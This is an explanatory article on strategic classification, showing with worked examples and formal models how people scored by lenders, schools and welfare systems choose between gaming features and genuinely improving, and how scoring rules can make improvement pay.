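# Gaming a Score or Earning It: How Costs Decide Between Manipulating Features and Improving Real Qualities in Automated Scoring

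## Features, hidden qualities and the ways a user can respond to a score

An automated scoring system turns observable facts about a person or organisation into a number, and someone acts on that number. Banks score loan applicants, governments score households to decide who receives welfare, and universities rank applicants partly by their test marks. They want to know whether an applicant will repay, how poor a household is or how able a student is, but they cannot observe these things directly.

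The *user* is the person or organisation that the system scores and that wants a better result. The *scorer* sets the scoring rule and acts on the scores. A *feature* is anything about the user that the rule takes as input, such as a test mark or a declared income. The *underlying quality* is what the scorer wants to know but has to infer. A user can try to raise the score by *gaming* (many researchers call it manipulation), which changes the features but not the quality, or by *improvement*, which changes the quality and, through it, the features. Gaming usually takes less effort, since a form is easier to alter than an income, and the effort each option takes largely determines what a sensible user does.

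### How a lender builds a score

Consumer lending is a convenient running example because the procedure is public. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes it. A model builder starts with a sample of past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows. The sample must include many defaults, at least 1,500 by a traditional rule of thumb. From the borrowers' records at the start of the period, the builder constructs candidate features, sometimes hundreds of them, such as how often a borrower paid late, how old the accounts are, and how much of the available credit is in use. The builder then uses a statistical procedure, typically logistic regression, to relate those features to what the borrowers did over a later period, often 18 to 24 months.

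A typical model keeps only eight to fifteen of the candidate features. It assigns points to each value of a feature and adds them up to get the score. The builder tests the model on a "hold-out" sample of borrowers whose data weren't used to estimate it, and usually drops any feature that fails to predict there. Each lender then chooses its own *threshold*, the lowest score at which an applicant gets the loan.

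Scores of this kind do distinguish people by how likely they are to fall behind on payments. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score (300 to 850), looked at how new accounts turned out. About 40 percent of accounts held by people with scores below 520 later went ninety days overdue or worse, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those held by people with scores of 760 or above.

A model includes a feature because it predicts repayment, even if it doesn't cause repayment. One example is credit utilisation, the outstanding balance divided by the credit limit. The Federal Reserve explains that high utilisation can be a sign that someone has lost income or cannot keep debts under control. People can lower their utilisation without fixing either problem.

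### Four responses to the same score

Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 a year and owes $4,600 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, so utilisation is 92 percent. The lender awards points by utilisation band (above 90 percent, 50 to 90 percent, below 50 percent), and the applicant's score falls slightly short of the threshold.

The applicant can misreport their income by writing $45,000 on the form. This makes the feature false and does not change the applicant's ability to repay.

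The applicant can instead phone the card company and ask for a higher limit. If the company agrees to $10,000, utilisation falls to 46 percent, which moves the applicant from the worst band to the best. Every figure on the record is true, but the applicant still owes $4,600 and still earns $30,000.

A slower option is to work extra shifts and pay the card down to $2,300. This brings utilisation to the same 46 percent as the phone call did, but it counts as improvement because the applicant now has half the debt and a higher income.

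Finally, the applicant can do nothing. This costs nothing and makes sense for someone who already clears the threshold or has no realistic chance of reaching it.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model lending with much the same choices. Each user has a true number (real income) and an observable one (declared income), which start out equal. Faking raises only the observable number, at a low cost. Improving raises both, at a high cost. Honest disclosure changes neither and is free. The raised credit limit doesn't obviously fit this model, because the applicant has declared nothing untrue, but it affects the lender in the same way as faking does, since the score goes up and the chance of repayment stays the same.

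For that reason both the false income and the raised limit count as gaming. *Misreporting* is gaming through false statements or records. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) defines an improvement action as one that affects both the true attribute and the observable feature, and a gaming action as one that affects only the feature. Honesty is not part of this definition, but it matters a good deal for enforcement. A lender who asks for payslips can catch the invented $45,000 and penalise it, whereas an audit of the raised limit would find an accurate record.

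The definition also does not depend on whether the scorer makes a mistake. A sound borrower may fall below a strict threshold, and Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, points out that people who deserve a favourable decision may also want to strategise if they expect the rule to turn them down. If such a borrower gets the limit raised, receives the loan and repays it, the borrower has gamed the score without causing the lender a loss.

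It is also not always possible to tell from the feature which response took place. Someone who pays down a credit card out of wages has improved, but someone who pays it down with a loan from a cousin, which no credit agency records, still owes the money. Much of the research simplifies the problem by sorting features into those that affect the quality and those that only correlate with it. In Podimata's examples, someone who opens more credit cards has not become more creditworthy, while a student who studies more to meet an admission threshold has become a better candidate.

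Coaching for an exam can combine gaming with real improvement. A preparation course might spend one hour on algebra and the next on how to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice paper. The algebra probably raises the student's ability along with the mark, while the elimination technique raises mostly the mark. How much of the course counts as gaming also depends on what the scorer wants to measure. Working quickly under pressure is only an exam technique to a mathematics department, but perhaps a real qualification to an air traffic control school. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, the organisers paid private contractors according to how far pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether drilling pupils on similar items from other tests would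 have been acceptable.

### Why a rule that predicted well can fail

The lender estimated its rule on people who had no particular reason to change their features, but future applicants do have one, because the rule now determines what they get. Researchers call the study of this situation *strategic classification*. In the standard set-up, which Podimata traces to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, the scorer announces a rule and users then choose their *best response*, the action with the greatest benefit minus cost under that rule.

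Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out how large the resulting error is. Take the simplest version of their model, with a single feature. The score rises by β for each unit of the feature, and pushing the feature up by *a* units without changing anything real costs the user *ca*²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The user's net gain is

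β*a* − *ca*²/2,

which is greatest at *a* = β/*c*. The score therefore goes up by β × β/*c* = β²/*c*, and none of that increase reflects a better outcome. The square matters. If the scorer doubles the weight on a feature, users push it twice as far and each unit counts double, so the inflation is four times as large. The features that predicted best in the old data, and so received the most weight, are the ones most worth gaming.

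If *c* is the same for everyone, the scorer can correct for gaming. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, every score is 1 point too high, so the scorer can subtract 1 point from everybody and predict as well as before. Users then gain nothing from gaming, but they still spend resources on it because anyone who abstained would end up with a score 1 point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium of wasteful and futile manipulation.

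Gaming becomes a problem when its cost differs between users. A user's *gaming ability* is how low their cost of gaming is. If a second user has *c* = 1, perhaps because of a helpful accountant, their score rises by 4 points instead of 1. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay then have scores 3 points apart, and a uniform correction can't close the gap. The scorer generally can't see each user's cost and so can't correct scores individually, which means a high score may reflect either reliability or a low cost of gaming.

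Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, apply the argument to default prediction, where a better score brings a lower interest rate and borrowers' manipulation costs vary and are known only to them. Coefficients estimated on clean historical data no longer hold once borrowers respond. When the lender re-estimates the model, the intercept, the slope or both are lower than before, unless the feature had no predictive value. In one version of the model, where a borrower can either inflate the feature by a fixed amount or leave it alone, a lender may do best by putting extra weight on a strongly predictive feature. Every borrower then inflates it by the same amount, and the lender can restore accuracy with a uniform deduction, which shows that much of the damage comes from differences between borrowers.

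The Federal Reserve reports that builders of general credit scores typically re-estimate them every couple of years to keep up with changing credit markets. But a new estimate needs new outcomes, which take a year or two to arrive.

The classical models assume that changing a feature doesn't change a user's outcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) instead assumes that the old relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features, so an applicant who reaches 46 percent utilisation repays as often as people who were already there. The rule then keeps predicting correctly however many people respond to it. Real responses presumably fall between the two assumptions. For example, the applicants with the extra shifts and the raised limit have the same utilisation, but the relation holds only for the one with the extra shifts.

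### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

*Goodhart's law* is one of two well-known maxims on this subject. It comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, places the first reference to the law in a paper on British monetary management from a Sydney conference in July 1975. Central banks had been setting targets for the money supply, and according to Radix UK's *Big data*, whichever target a country picked soon lost its relationship to national income. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart does not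 seem to have intended a general theory. An account in his voice, which a blog reposted without attribution as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

*Campbell's law* comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who wrote in the 1970s about evaluating government programmes. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples include both sorts of gaming. Some police departments, under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, failed to record complaints. Soviet factories with output targets set by weight made real products but favoured the heaviest ones.

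Both maxims are useful warnings, but neither distinguishes gaming from improvement. A borrower who pays off debts because the bank rewards it is also responding to a target, and that may not make the measure any worse. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, did not distinguish the two when he suggested, in a remark quoted by Gamba and Hennessy, that credit scores may no longer mean what they did now that borrowers are "so focused on their scores and working hard to get them up". Whether the scores have lost meaning depends on what borrowers do to raise them.

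*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways a measure can fail under Goodhart's law. Only one involves people who set out to game the measure. The others are a gap between measure and goal, a relation between them that changes at extreme values, and a correlation with no causal link behind it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful for the goal depends on how the gap between the two is distributed, particularly on how likely very large gaps are.

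Neither maxim identifies who will game a score. That depends on what each response costs, how far it raises the score (its *effectiveness*) and what happens to those the scorer catches. Formal models take these quantities as given and derive the best response, so they can establish which conditions favour improvement, but not whether real users face those conditions. In experiments, researchers can measure the costs, or set them and observe what people choose, though usually for modest stakes and over a short time. Records from welfare, credit, exam and hospital scores show how people behave when a lot depends on the result, but they seldom include the underlying quality, so a rise in scores can be hard to interpret. Researchers also test scoring software by altering an essay or a job application and scoring it again, which measures the effectiveness of a change but not how many people would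 bother to make it.

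## Models of the user's choice between gaming and improving

### A game in which users can only change features

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books at home to predict how an applicant will do. Parents who knew this could buy books and never open them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with this example. The paper's game is the standard set-up of strategic classification, in which the scorer announces a rule and users choose their best response.

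Both sides know what it costs to change the features. Acceptance is worth +1 to the user and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. A user who already passes does nothing. A user who fails finds the passing set of features that costs least to reach, and switches to it if that cost is below 2 and otherwise changes nothing.

Suppose each extra book costs 0.01 and the threshold is 300 books. A family with 120 books buys the 180 it needs for 1.8, but a family with 90 would have to spend 2.1 and doesn't buy any. Every family that starts with more than 100 books therefore passes, and the scorer can no longer distinguish a family that started with 120 from one that started with 300.

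The game leaves out improvement, because the scorer wants to classify users by the features they started with. Parents who bought the books and read them to their children would count the same as parents who left them in the attic. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as methods that aren't dishonest or against the rules but give an unintended advantage, so it is closer to the raised credit limit than to the invented income. The cost of gaming doesn't have to be money. In their experiment on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a spammer could make a message look more innocent by removing its link to malware, but the message would then serve no purpose.

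When a score uses several features, the user also has to decide which ones to change. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, work out the least costly way to raise the score under different kinds of cost. If each unit of change in a feature costs the same, the user should put all the effort into the feature with the lowest cost per point of score. If each further unit costs more than the last, the user should spread the effort across features, putting more into those that carry a lot of weight or cost little to change.

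### Adding improvement, with uncertain results

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, let the user game, improve or do nothing. Gaming and improving each have a fixed cost, and each raises the score by a random amount, the "boost". Acceptance is worth 1. The user compares

chance of acceptance after the action − chance of acceptance without it − cost of the action

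and picks the action for which this is largest. Doing nothing gives zero. For someone below the threshold the middle term is also zero, since they would certainly fail if they did nothing.

They assume that improvement costs at least as much as gaming and that, for any number of points, it is at least as likely to raise the score by at least that much. If one action both cost less and raised the score more, the user would always choose it.

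In one example, reaching the required score is worth 1 to the user. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 10 points, while improvement costs 0.5 and adds between 10 and 20, with every value in each range equally likely. For a user who is *d* points short, with *d* below 10, gaming works with probability 1 − *d*/10, so its net gain is 0.8 − *d*/10. Improvement always works for a user up to 10 points short, so its net gain is 0.5. For a user between 10 and 20 points short, the net gain from improvement is 1.5 − *d*/10.

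| Points short | Chance if gaming | Net gain from gaming | Chance if improving | Net gain from improving | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.5 | Game |
| 5 | 50% | 0.3 | 100% | 0.5 | Improve |
| 9 | 10% | −0.1 | 100% | 0.5 | Improve |
| 12 | 0% | −0.2 | 80% | 0.3 | Improve |
| 16 | 0% | −0.2 | 40% | −0.1 | Do nothing |

Users less than 3 points short do best by gaming, users between 3 and 15 points short by improving, and users further away by doing nothing. The boundary at 3 comes from the difference in cost. Improvement costs 0.3 more than gaming but is certain to work, so for a nearby user it is worth the extra money only if gaming would fail at least 30 percent of the time.

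If the cost of gaming falls to 0.05, this boundary moves out to 4.5 points. A user who is 4 points short switches from improving to gaming, and their chance of acceptance drops from 100 to 60 percent. They are still better off, with a net gain of 0.55 instead of 0.5. The outer boundary stays at 15 because gaming can't help anyone that far away, however low its cost.

Suppose the cost of gaming is again 0.2, but gaming also carries an expected penalty of 0.3. Gaming then costs as much as improvement and achieves less, so it is never the better choice.

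Users far from the threshold never game in this example because the two ranges of boosts don't overlap. Suppose instead that improvement adds only 4 to 12 points, while gaming still costs 0.2 and adds 0 to 10. If improvement costs 0.4, the pattern is the same as before: users less than 2 points short game, and those between 2 and 8.8 points short improve. If it costs 0.55, users less than 3.5 points short game and those between 3.5 and 6 improve, but those between 6 and 8 also game, because improvement could still leave them short and now costs much more than gaming. At 0.7, nobody improves, and everyone within 8 points games.

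Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under fairly mild conditions, these three patterns are the only ones possible. Which pattern occurs depends only on the costs and the boosts, so changing the threshold moves all the boundaries with it but doesn't change the pattern.

In all three patterns, the users closest to the threshold choose gaming. The two researchers suggest a parallel with academic cheating, citing a report that students who cheat typically have higher grades. This support is weak because the report is a web page of cheating statistics, and cheating may itself have raised the grades.

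### Why gaming is usually cheaper

Nearly all of these models assume that gaming costs less than improving, and there is a general argument for this. A borrower can get to 46 percent credit utilisation in various ways, only some of which also make the borrower more likely to repay. A borrower who cares only about the score can choose the cheapest of them all. Wanting to become more reliable as well limits the choice to the ways that also improve repayment, and the cheapest of those can't cost less than the cheapest overall.

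This argument is limited because the easiest way to reach a given set of features may be a real improvement. If an examiner watches a candidate swim 200 metres, learning to swim is probably easier than any trick. The argument also compares different ways of reaching the same features, whereas in the worked example improvement takes more effort and gets the user further.

Speed is one of several things that widen the gap in practice. A phone call to the card company takes minutes, while paying down the card out of extra wages takes months. If the application is due on Friday, the applicant may not have time to improve.

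Tricks are also reusable. Once somebody works out how to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice paper, a tutor can teach the technique to a whole class in an hour, but every student has to learn algebra individually. A person who games can also often stop just over the threshold. Someone who invents an income, for example, can write down exactly the figure the lender requires. Real improvement tends to come in larger steps, so an applicant who is slightly underqualified for a job may have to complete an entire course to qualify.

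Alhanouti and Naghizadeh used figures on American credit scores to set the parameters of their simulations. One way to game a credit score is to rent a "tradeline", which means paying to appear on the record of a stranger's well-kept account. Ways to improve include paying on time and taking out a credit-builder loan, a small loan meant to establish a record of repayment. They put the average gain from gaming at 7 to 45 points for around $300, and from improvement at 45 to 85 points for around $390.

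Gaming therefore costs less per attempt but more per point. At the midpoints of those ranges, a point costs about $11.50 through gaming and $6 through improvement. A borrower 20 points short will mostly care about the price of an attempt, while one 60 points short can't close the gap by gaming. These figures are rough because many come from companies that sell credit products and from personal-finance websites. The simulations also seem to exaggerate the boosts. They set improvement at 0.45 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 85 points is only about 0.15 of the FICO range.

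### What works against gaming

In the worked example, anything that closes the cost difference of 0.3 stops gaming. An expected penalty of 0.3 would do this, such as a 10 percent chance of a fine worth three times as much as acceptance. The scorer may not need a fine. If it catches 30 percent of gamers and rejects them, a user just short of the threshold has at most a 70 percent chance of being accepted by gaming. The net gain is then at most 0.5, which is no better than improving. If the scorer catches only 10 percent, the boundary shrinks from 3 points to about 2.2.

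Conscience works in much the same way. These models leave it out, but it could easily be added as a further cost of gaming that differs from person to person. In the example, a user willing to give up 0.3 to avoid cheating would never game. Conscience presumably restrains people more from lying on a form than from using a trick the rules allow.

Improvement may also have benefits unrelated to the score. A borrower who clears a debt stops paying interest on it, and a student who learns algebra can use it later. If these benefits are worth 0.2, the net cost of improvement drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Then only users less than 1 point short game the score, and improvement is worthwhile for users up to 17 points short instead of 15. A penalty can't raise the 15-point limit, because it makes gaming less attractive without making improvement more attractive.

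### Users who face the same scorer again

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows how lasting improvement affects a user's choice between gaming and improving. In the model, each point of gaming or improvement raises the score by one point, but improvement costs more. A user who faces only one decision therefore always chooses gaming. When decisions repeat, the user has to game from scratch each time but keeps part of any earlier improvement, just as a skill acquired for one test may remain for the next.

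Suppose a point of improvement costs 5 and a point of gaming costs 2. A user who keeps 80 percent of a new skill until the next test saves 4 then, because there is less left to buy. If the user values next period's money at 90 percent of today's, that saving is worth 3.6 now, so the long-run cost of the point is only 1.4. In general it is

(1 − *vk*) × the price of improvement,

where *k* is the share of the skill that the user keeps and *v* is how much they value the next period relative to this one. Improvement can now compete with gaming at 2. If the user keeps only half of the skill, however, the long-run cost is 2.75, and Huang and colleagues prove that such a user never improves, whatever thresholds the scorer sets.

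They also find a pattern that reverses part of the worked example. For a middle range of thresholds, users close to the threshold improve, those further away game, and the furthest do nothing. In this model, both actions always work and cost more the further a user has to go. A user close to the threshold can reach it with a small investment and then maintain it. A user further away would have to make a large investment immediately, so gaming is the better choice.

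Users near the threshold aren't always the ones who game. If gaming has a fixed cost and may fail, as when a student pays an impostor to sit an exam, it suits users near the threshold, who need only a little luck to pass. If gaming and improving both work reliably and their costs rise with each point gained, those same users may have the least reason to game.

Users can also combine gaming and improving. Huang and colleagues find that some do this when the threshold is low and passing brings advantages, such as more attention from a teacher. These users improve part of the way and game the rest because they expect those advantages to raise their skill later.

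### Do people respond as precisely as this?

In the models so far, all users know the rule and their own costs, and they calculate correctly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that these assumptions don't fit people's actual scores. In Hardt's game, users either move exactly to the threshold or don't move at all. In the book example, no family would have between 101 and 299 books, and a large group would have exactly 300. They prove that if perfectly informed, rational users respond at all, the distribution of scores must have a jump of this kind, even when costs differ between users.

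Two of their examples show no such jump. In 2003 many American lenders required a FICO score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, but the distribution of scores in a dataset from that year looks smooth. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and the rounding affects how many customers come. Restaurants can post fake reviews, yet ratings don't cluster just above the rounding points.

New York's high school exit exams showed jumps at the pass marks until grading reforms in 2012, because teachers raised marks that fell slightly short. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the marks, so the assumption of a perfect response fit them well. Students' own efforts left no jump once teachers could no longer adjust the marks, so the assumption did not fit the students.

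The credit data are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Lenders use different thresholds and consider other information, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, and borrowers can't control their FICO scores exactly. Random boosts like those in the worked example would also remove the pile-up, because users would land at different distances above or below the threshold.

But they wouldn't remove the gap below it. Users who start between 3 and 15 points short all improve and gain at least 10 points, so they end up no more than 5 points short. Those who start more than 15 points short stay where they are, which leaves nobody between 5 and 15 points short. The FICO scores have no gap like this, which suggests that costs vary widely between people or that many borrowers don't respond to the threshold.

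Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a model of "noisy response", in which each user responds correctly to a slightly wrong version of the rule and the errors average out to zero. Some users go further than they need to and others stop too soon, so the distribution of scores changes smoothly when the scorer adjusts the rule. No user spends more than acceptance is worth. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a scorer who expects noisy responses also ends up with a less conservative rule than one who expects perfect responses.

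People's errors may not average out to zero, though. In an experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues, people who had to decide which features to change tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. These errors were worse when there were more features or the weights were very unequal. When the weights were similar, some participants put disproportionate effort into whichever feature they started lowest on.

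Such a mistake can raise a user's costs or lead to a rejection. Suppose a score is 0.8 times one feature plus 0.2 times another, and changing a feature by *a* units costs *a*². A user who is 2.6 points short should raise the first feature by about 3.1 and the second by about 0.8, at a total cost of about 10. Another user, also 2.6 points short, has equal values on both features but believes that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. This user raises the features by 3 and 2, at a cost of 13, and ends up 0.2 points above the threshold. If the second feature had started 5 units higher than the first, with the same true score, the user would have thought they were only 1.6 points short. They would have gained only about 1.7 points and been rejected despite the cost of the changes.

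A scorer often benefits when users are bad at gaming, but Ebrahimi and colleagues also construct cases where it does worse, because qualified users fall short by mistake while unqualified ones overshoot and are accepted.

A scorer can make users' errors larger by keeping the rule secret, so that they have to estimate it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the scorer then doesn't know which rule users believe they face, and so can't predict what they will do. Most methods for making a rule resistant to gaming assume that users know the rule, so a scorer who hides the rule and relies on these methods may be preparing for the wrong response.

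### Imitating people who succeed

A student about to take an exam doesn't know what mark they would get without cheating, so they can't work out how many points they need. But they do know roughly how good and weak students tend to score. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, model users who have only this kind of knowledge and try to imitate qualified people.

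A user who games acquires the features of a qualified person, for example by hiring an impostor, but the scorer may catch and reject the user. A user who tries to improve may succeed and become qualified. One who fails gets slightly better features but remains unqualified. Suppose 80 percent of qualified people pass, along with 40 percent of those who try to improve and fail, and an attempt at improvement succeeds half the time. An improver then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the scorer catches 10 percent of gamers, a gamer passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

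Here gaming is both cheaper and more effective than improvement, a case Alhanouti and Naghizadeh rule out by assumption. Their assumption seems reasonable for tradelines and credit-builder loans, but not for impostors. If the scorer catches 30 percent of gamers, a gamer's chance of passing falls to 0.56, and users will game only if gaming costs at least 0.04 less than improving.

Xie and colleagues also find that the share of gamers keeps rising with the threshold if the probability that improvement works and the probability that the scorer catches a gamer add up to at least 1. When the threshold is extremely high, almost nobody passes either way, so users choose the action with the lower cost. This result depends on the model's requirement that every unqualified user either game or improve. In the worked example, users with no realistic chance of passing do nothing.

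Users may also not choose between two clearly labelled actions. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, they choose only how far to move their features, and the move changes their outcome with some probability. The modeller therefore doesn't have to specify in advance which features can be gamed and which reflect real improvement.

People may just copy someone who seems to be doing well instead of calculating. Couto, Barsotti and Santos study this in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), which extends their earlier lending model to populations of limited size. From time to time, a user compares payoffs with another user of the same type, and is more likely to switch to the other's behaviour if the other's payoff is higher. Lenders also copy each other, choosing between a medium and a high threshold.

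In their main example, a loan is worth 50 to the user, faking costs 1 and improving costs 5. At a lender with a medium threshold, an unqualified user gets 49 by faking and 45 by improving. At a lender with a high threshold, both fail, and the payoffs are −1 and −5. Faking is ahead by 4 in either case. An improver who compares payoffs with a faker switches only about 52 percent of the time, but the advantage accumulates over many comparisons. With 100 lenders and 200 users, half of them qualified, the population spends nearly all its time in a state where every unqualified user fakes and every lender sets a high threshold. The faking therefore doesn't work, and qualified users have to spend money to meet a standard they shouldn't need to meet.

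If lenders with a medium threshold could spot every fake, improving would be ahead of faking by 46 at those lenders, and the population would settle on medium thresholds and honest improvement. But with only 10 lenders among the 300 participants, the population falls back into the bad state about 14 percent of the time. In such a small group, a few chance switches are enough to make every lender strict. Users then go back to faking, because they fail either way and faking costs less than improving. As in the model by Xie and colleagues, unqualified users can't choose to do nothing, although Couto and colleagues report that this simplification made little difference in their earlier work.

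### Costs that depend on earlier decisions

Even a user who calculates perfectly needs to know what gaming costs, and that can change from year to year. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, use this example to argue that a scorer's rule affects how much it costs later users to game it.

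Their model covers two rounds of admissions with different applicants. The college knows the cost of gaming in the first round. For the second, it knows only a range of possible costs, which depends on the weights it chose in the first. In a simulation with SAT marks and extracurricular activities, a college that ignored this connection had about 34 gamers per 100 applicants in the first round and 18 in the second. A college that took it into account had 37 in the first round but only 2.5 in the second, because its first-round weights had raised the cost of gaming. Over the two rounds, it misclassified about 34 applicants out of 200, compared with 50 for the other college.

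These results depend on how the researchers connect weights to costs, and the simulation appears to reverse the relationship in their own example. In the simulation, putting more weight on a feature allows the cost of gaming it to fall. In their example, test preparation prices fell when the test was given less weight, so more weight should raise them. Either could happen, because an important exam attracts both more tutors and more customers, and gaming gets cheaper only if the supply of help grows faster than demand.

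## Models of scoring rules that make improvement pay

A scorer could prevent gaming by using only features that users can't change, such as their date of birth, but then nobody would have a reason to improve either. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scorer can instead choose a rule under which users gain most by improving.

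### Effort, features and substitution

In their model, a user has a fixed budget of effort, such as ten hours a week, and divides it among several activities. The scorer can't see how the user spends the time. It sees only the features, and each feature depends on a weighted total of the user's effort:

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + … + αₘᵢ*x*ₘ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the time spent on activity *j*, and αⱼᵢ is how much an hour of that activity contributes to feature *i*. The function *f*ᵢ always rises but may flatten out, so the tenth hour can add less than the first. An activity can raise more than one feature, and different activities can raise the same one.

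The scorer then combines the features into a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider all *monotone* rules. Under a monotone rule, raising a feature never lowers the score, and there is always at least one feature that would increase the score if raised. Users therefore spend their whole budget. The simplest monotone rules are linear, meaning the scorer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

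The scorer decides how users should divide their effort among activities and looks for a rule that makes this division the user's best response. Because the scorer chooses which activities to encourage, the model needs no definition of gaming and can also cover harmful responses that involve no deceit. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern that parents may avoid food stamps if a child welfare risk score counts their family's use of public services.

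The main obstacle is that users may be able to substitute other activities for the desired one. If they can do so while keeping every feature at least as high and still have time left over, no monotone rule will make them stay with the desired activity, because they can use the spare time to raise their score further.

### A class with a test and homework

Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Each additional hour of an activity adds the same number of points.

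If the test has weight *w* and homework has weight 1 − *w*, an hour adds this much to the final grade:

- studying: 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2
- cheating in the test: 3*w*
- copying homework: 3(1 − *w*)

Studying is the best use of the student's time as long as neither weight exceeds two thirds. At exactly two thirds, one of the ways to cheat works just as well as studying.

| Weight on the test | An hour of studying | Better way to cheat, if cheating adds 3 | Better way to cheat, if cheating adds 5 |
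|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Raising the test mark by six points takes two hours of cheating or three hours of studying, and the same is true of the homework mark. Raising both by six points takes four hours of cheating but only three hours of studying, because the same studying improves both marks. Improvement can therefore be the best response even though gaming takes less effort for each feature separately.

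If cheating adds 5 points an hour, no choice of weights makes studying the better option. A student who splits an hour evenly between the two ways to cheat gains 2.5 points on each mark, while an hour of studying adds only 2 to each. A cleverer rule wouldn't help. If the teacher counted only the lower of the two marks, for example, ten hours of studying would earn 20 points and ten hours of evenly split cheating would earn 25.

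In general, some weights make students study if

(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1.

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 with cheating at 3 points, which is more than 1, and 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 with cheating at 5 points, which is less than 1.

The same reasoning applies to a review website that ranks restaurants by their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can raise its rating by buying fake reviews, or its visitor count by paying people to check in. Better food raises both, so a balanced ranking gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

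More features don't always help, though. Suppose an hour of reading adds 3 points to the test mark only, an hour of practice problems adds 3 to the homework mark only, and an hour on a website that sells leaked questions and finished homework adds 2 to each. The teacher can get students to read by grading only the test, or to practise by grading only the homework, but no weights get them to do both. Reading and practice add the same amount to the grade only if the two marks have equal weight. An hour of either then adds 1.5 points, while an hour on the website adds 2.

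### Why a linear rule is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule makes the desired division of effort a best response, some linear rule does too. If no set of weights works, then bonuses, minimum marks for each feature and other complicated monotone rules won't work either.

To see why, suppose the scorer wants all effort to go into studying. Let κ be the smallest amount of effort, in hours, that can replace one hour of studying without lowering any feature. κ is at most 1, because an hour of studying can replace itself. If cheating adds 5 points, 0.4 hours of cheating in the test and 0.4 hours of copying can replace an hour of studying, so κ is 0.8. The student saves 12 minutes for every hour of studying replaced, and no monotone rule can prevent the substitution.

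If κ is exactly 1, no such saving exists, and the proof constructs the weights. Finding κ is a linear programming problem, so it has a matching maximisation problem with the same answer. The matching problem is to choose weights that make an hour of studying earn as many points as possible while no activity earns more than 1 point an hour. Since the answer is also 1, there are weights under which studying earns 1 point an hour and nothing else earns more, and these give the scorer the linear rule it needs.

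If returns diminish, the scorer has to adjust the weights to how quickly each feature is still rising at the desired amount of effort. But whether suitable weights exist doesn't depend on the shape of the return curves or the size of the budget. Studying and cheating on the test add to the same total, and diminishing returns apply only to that total, so they don't change the rate at which one can replace the other.

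The scorer can induce any division of effort among several desired activities by choosing the right weights, provided that people couldn't produce the same features with less effort by replacing some mixture of those activities. A computer can quickly check whether this condition holds. Choosing the best of all achievable divisions can be much harder, although it remains manageable when the scorer approves of only a few activities.

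### Students who differ, and skills that last

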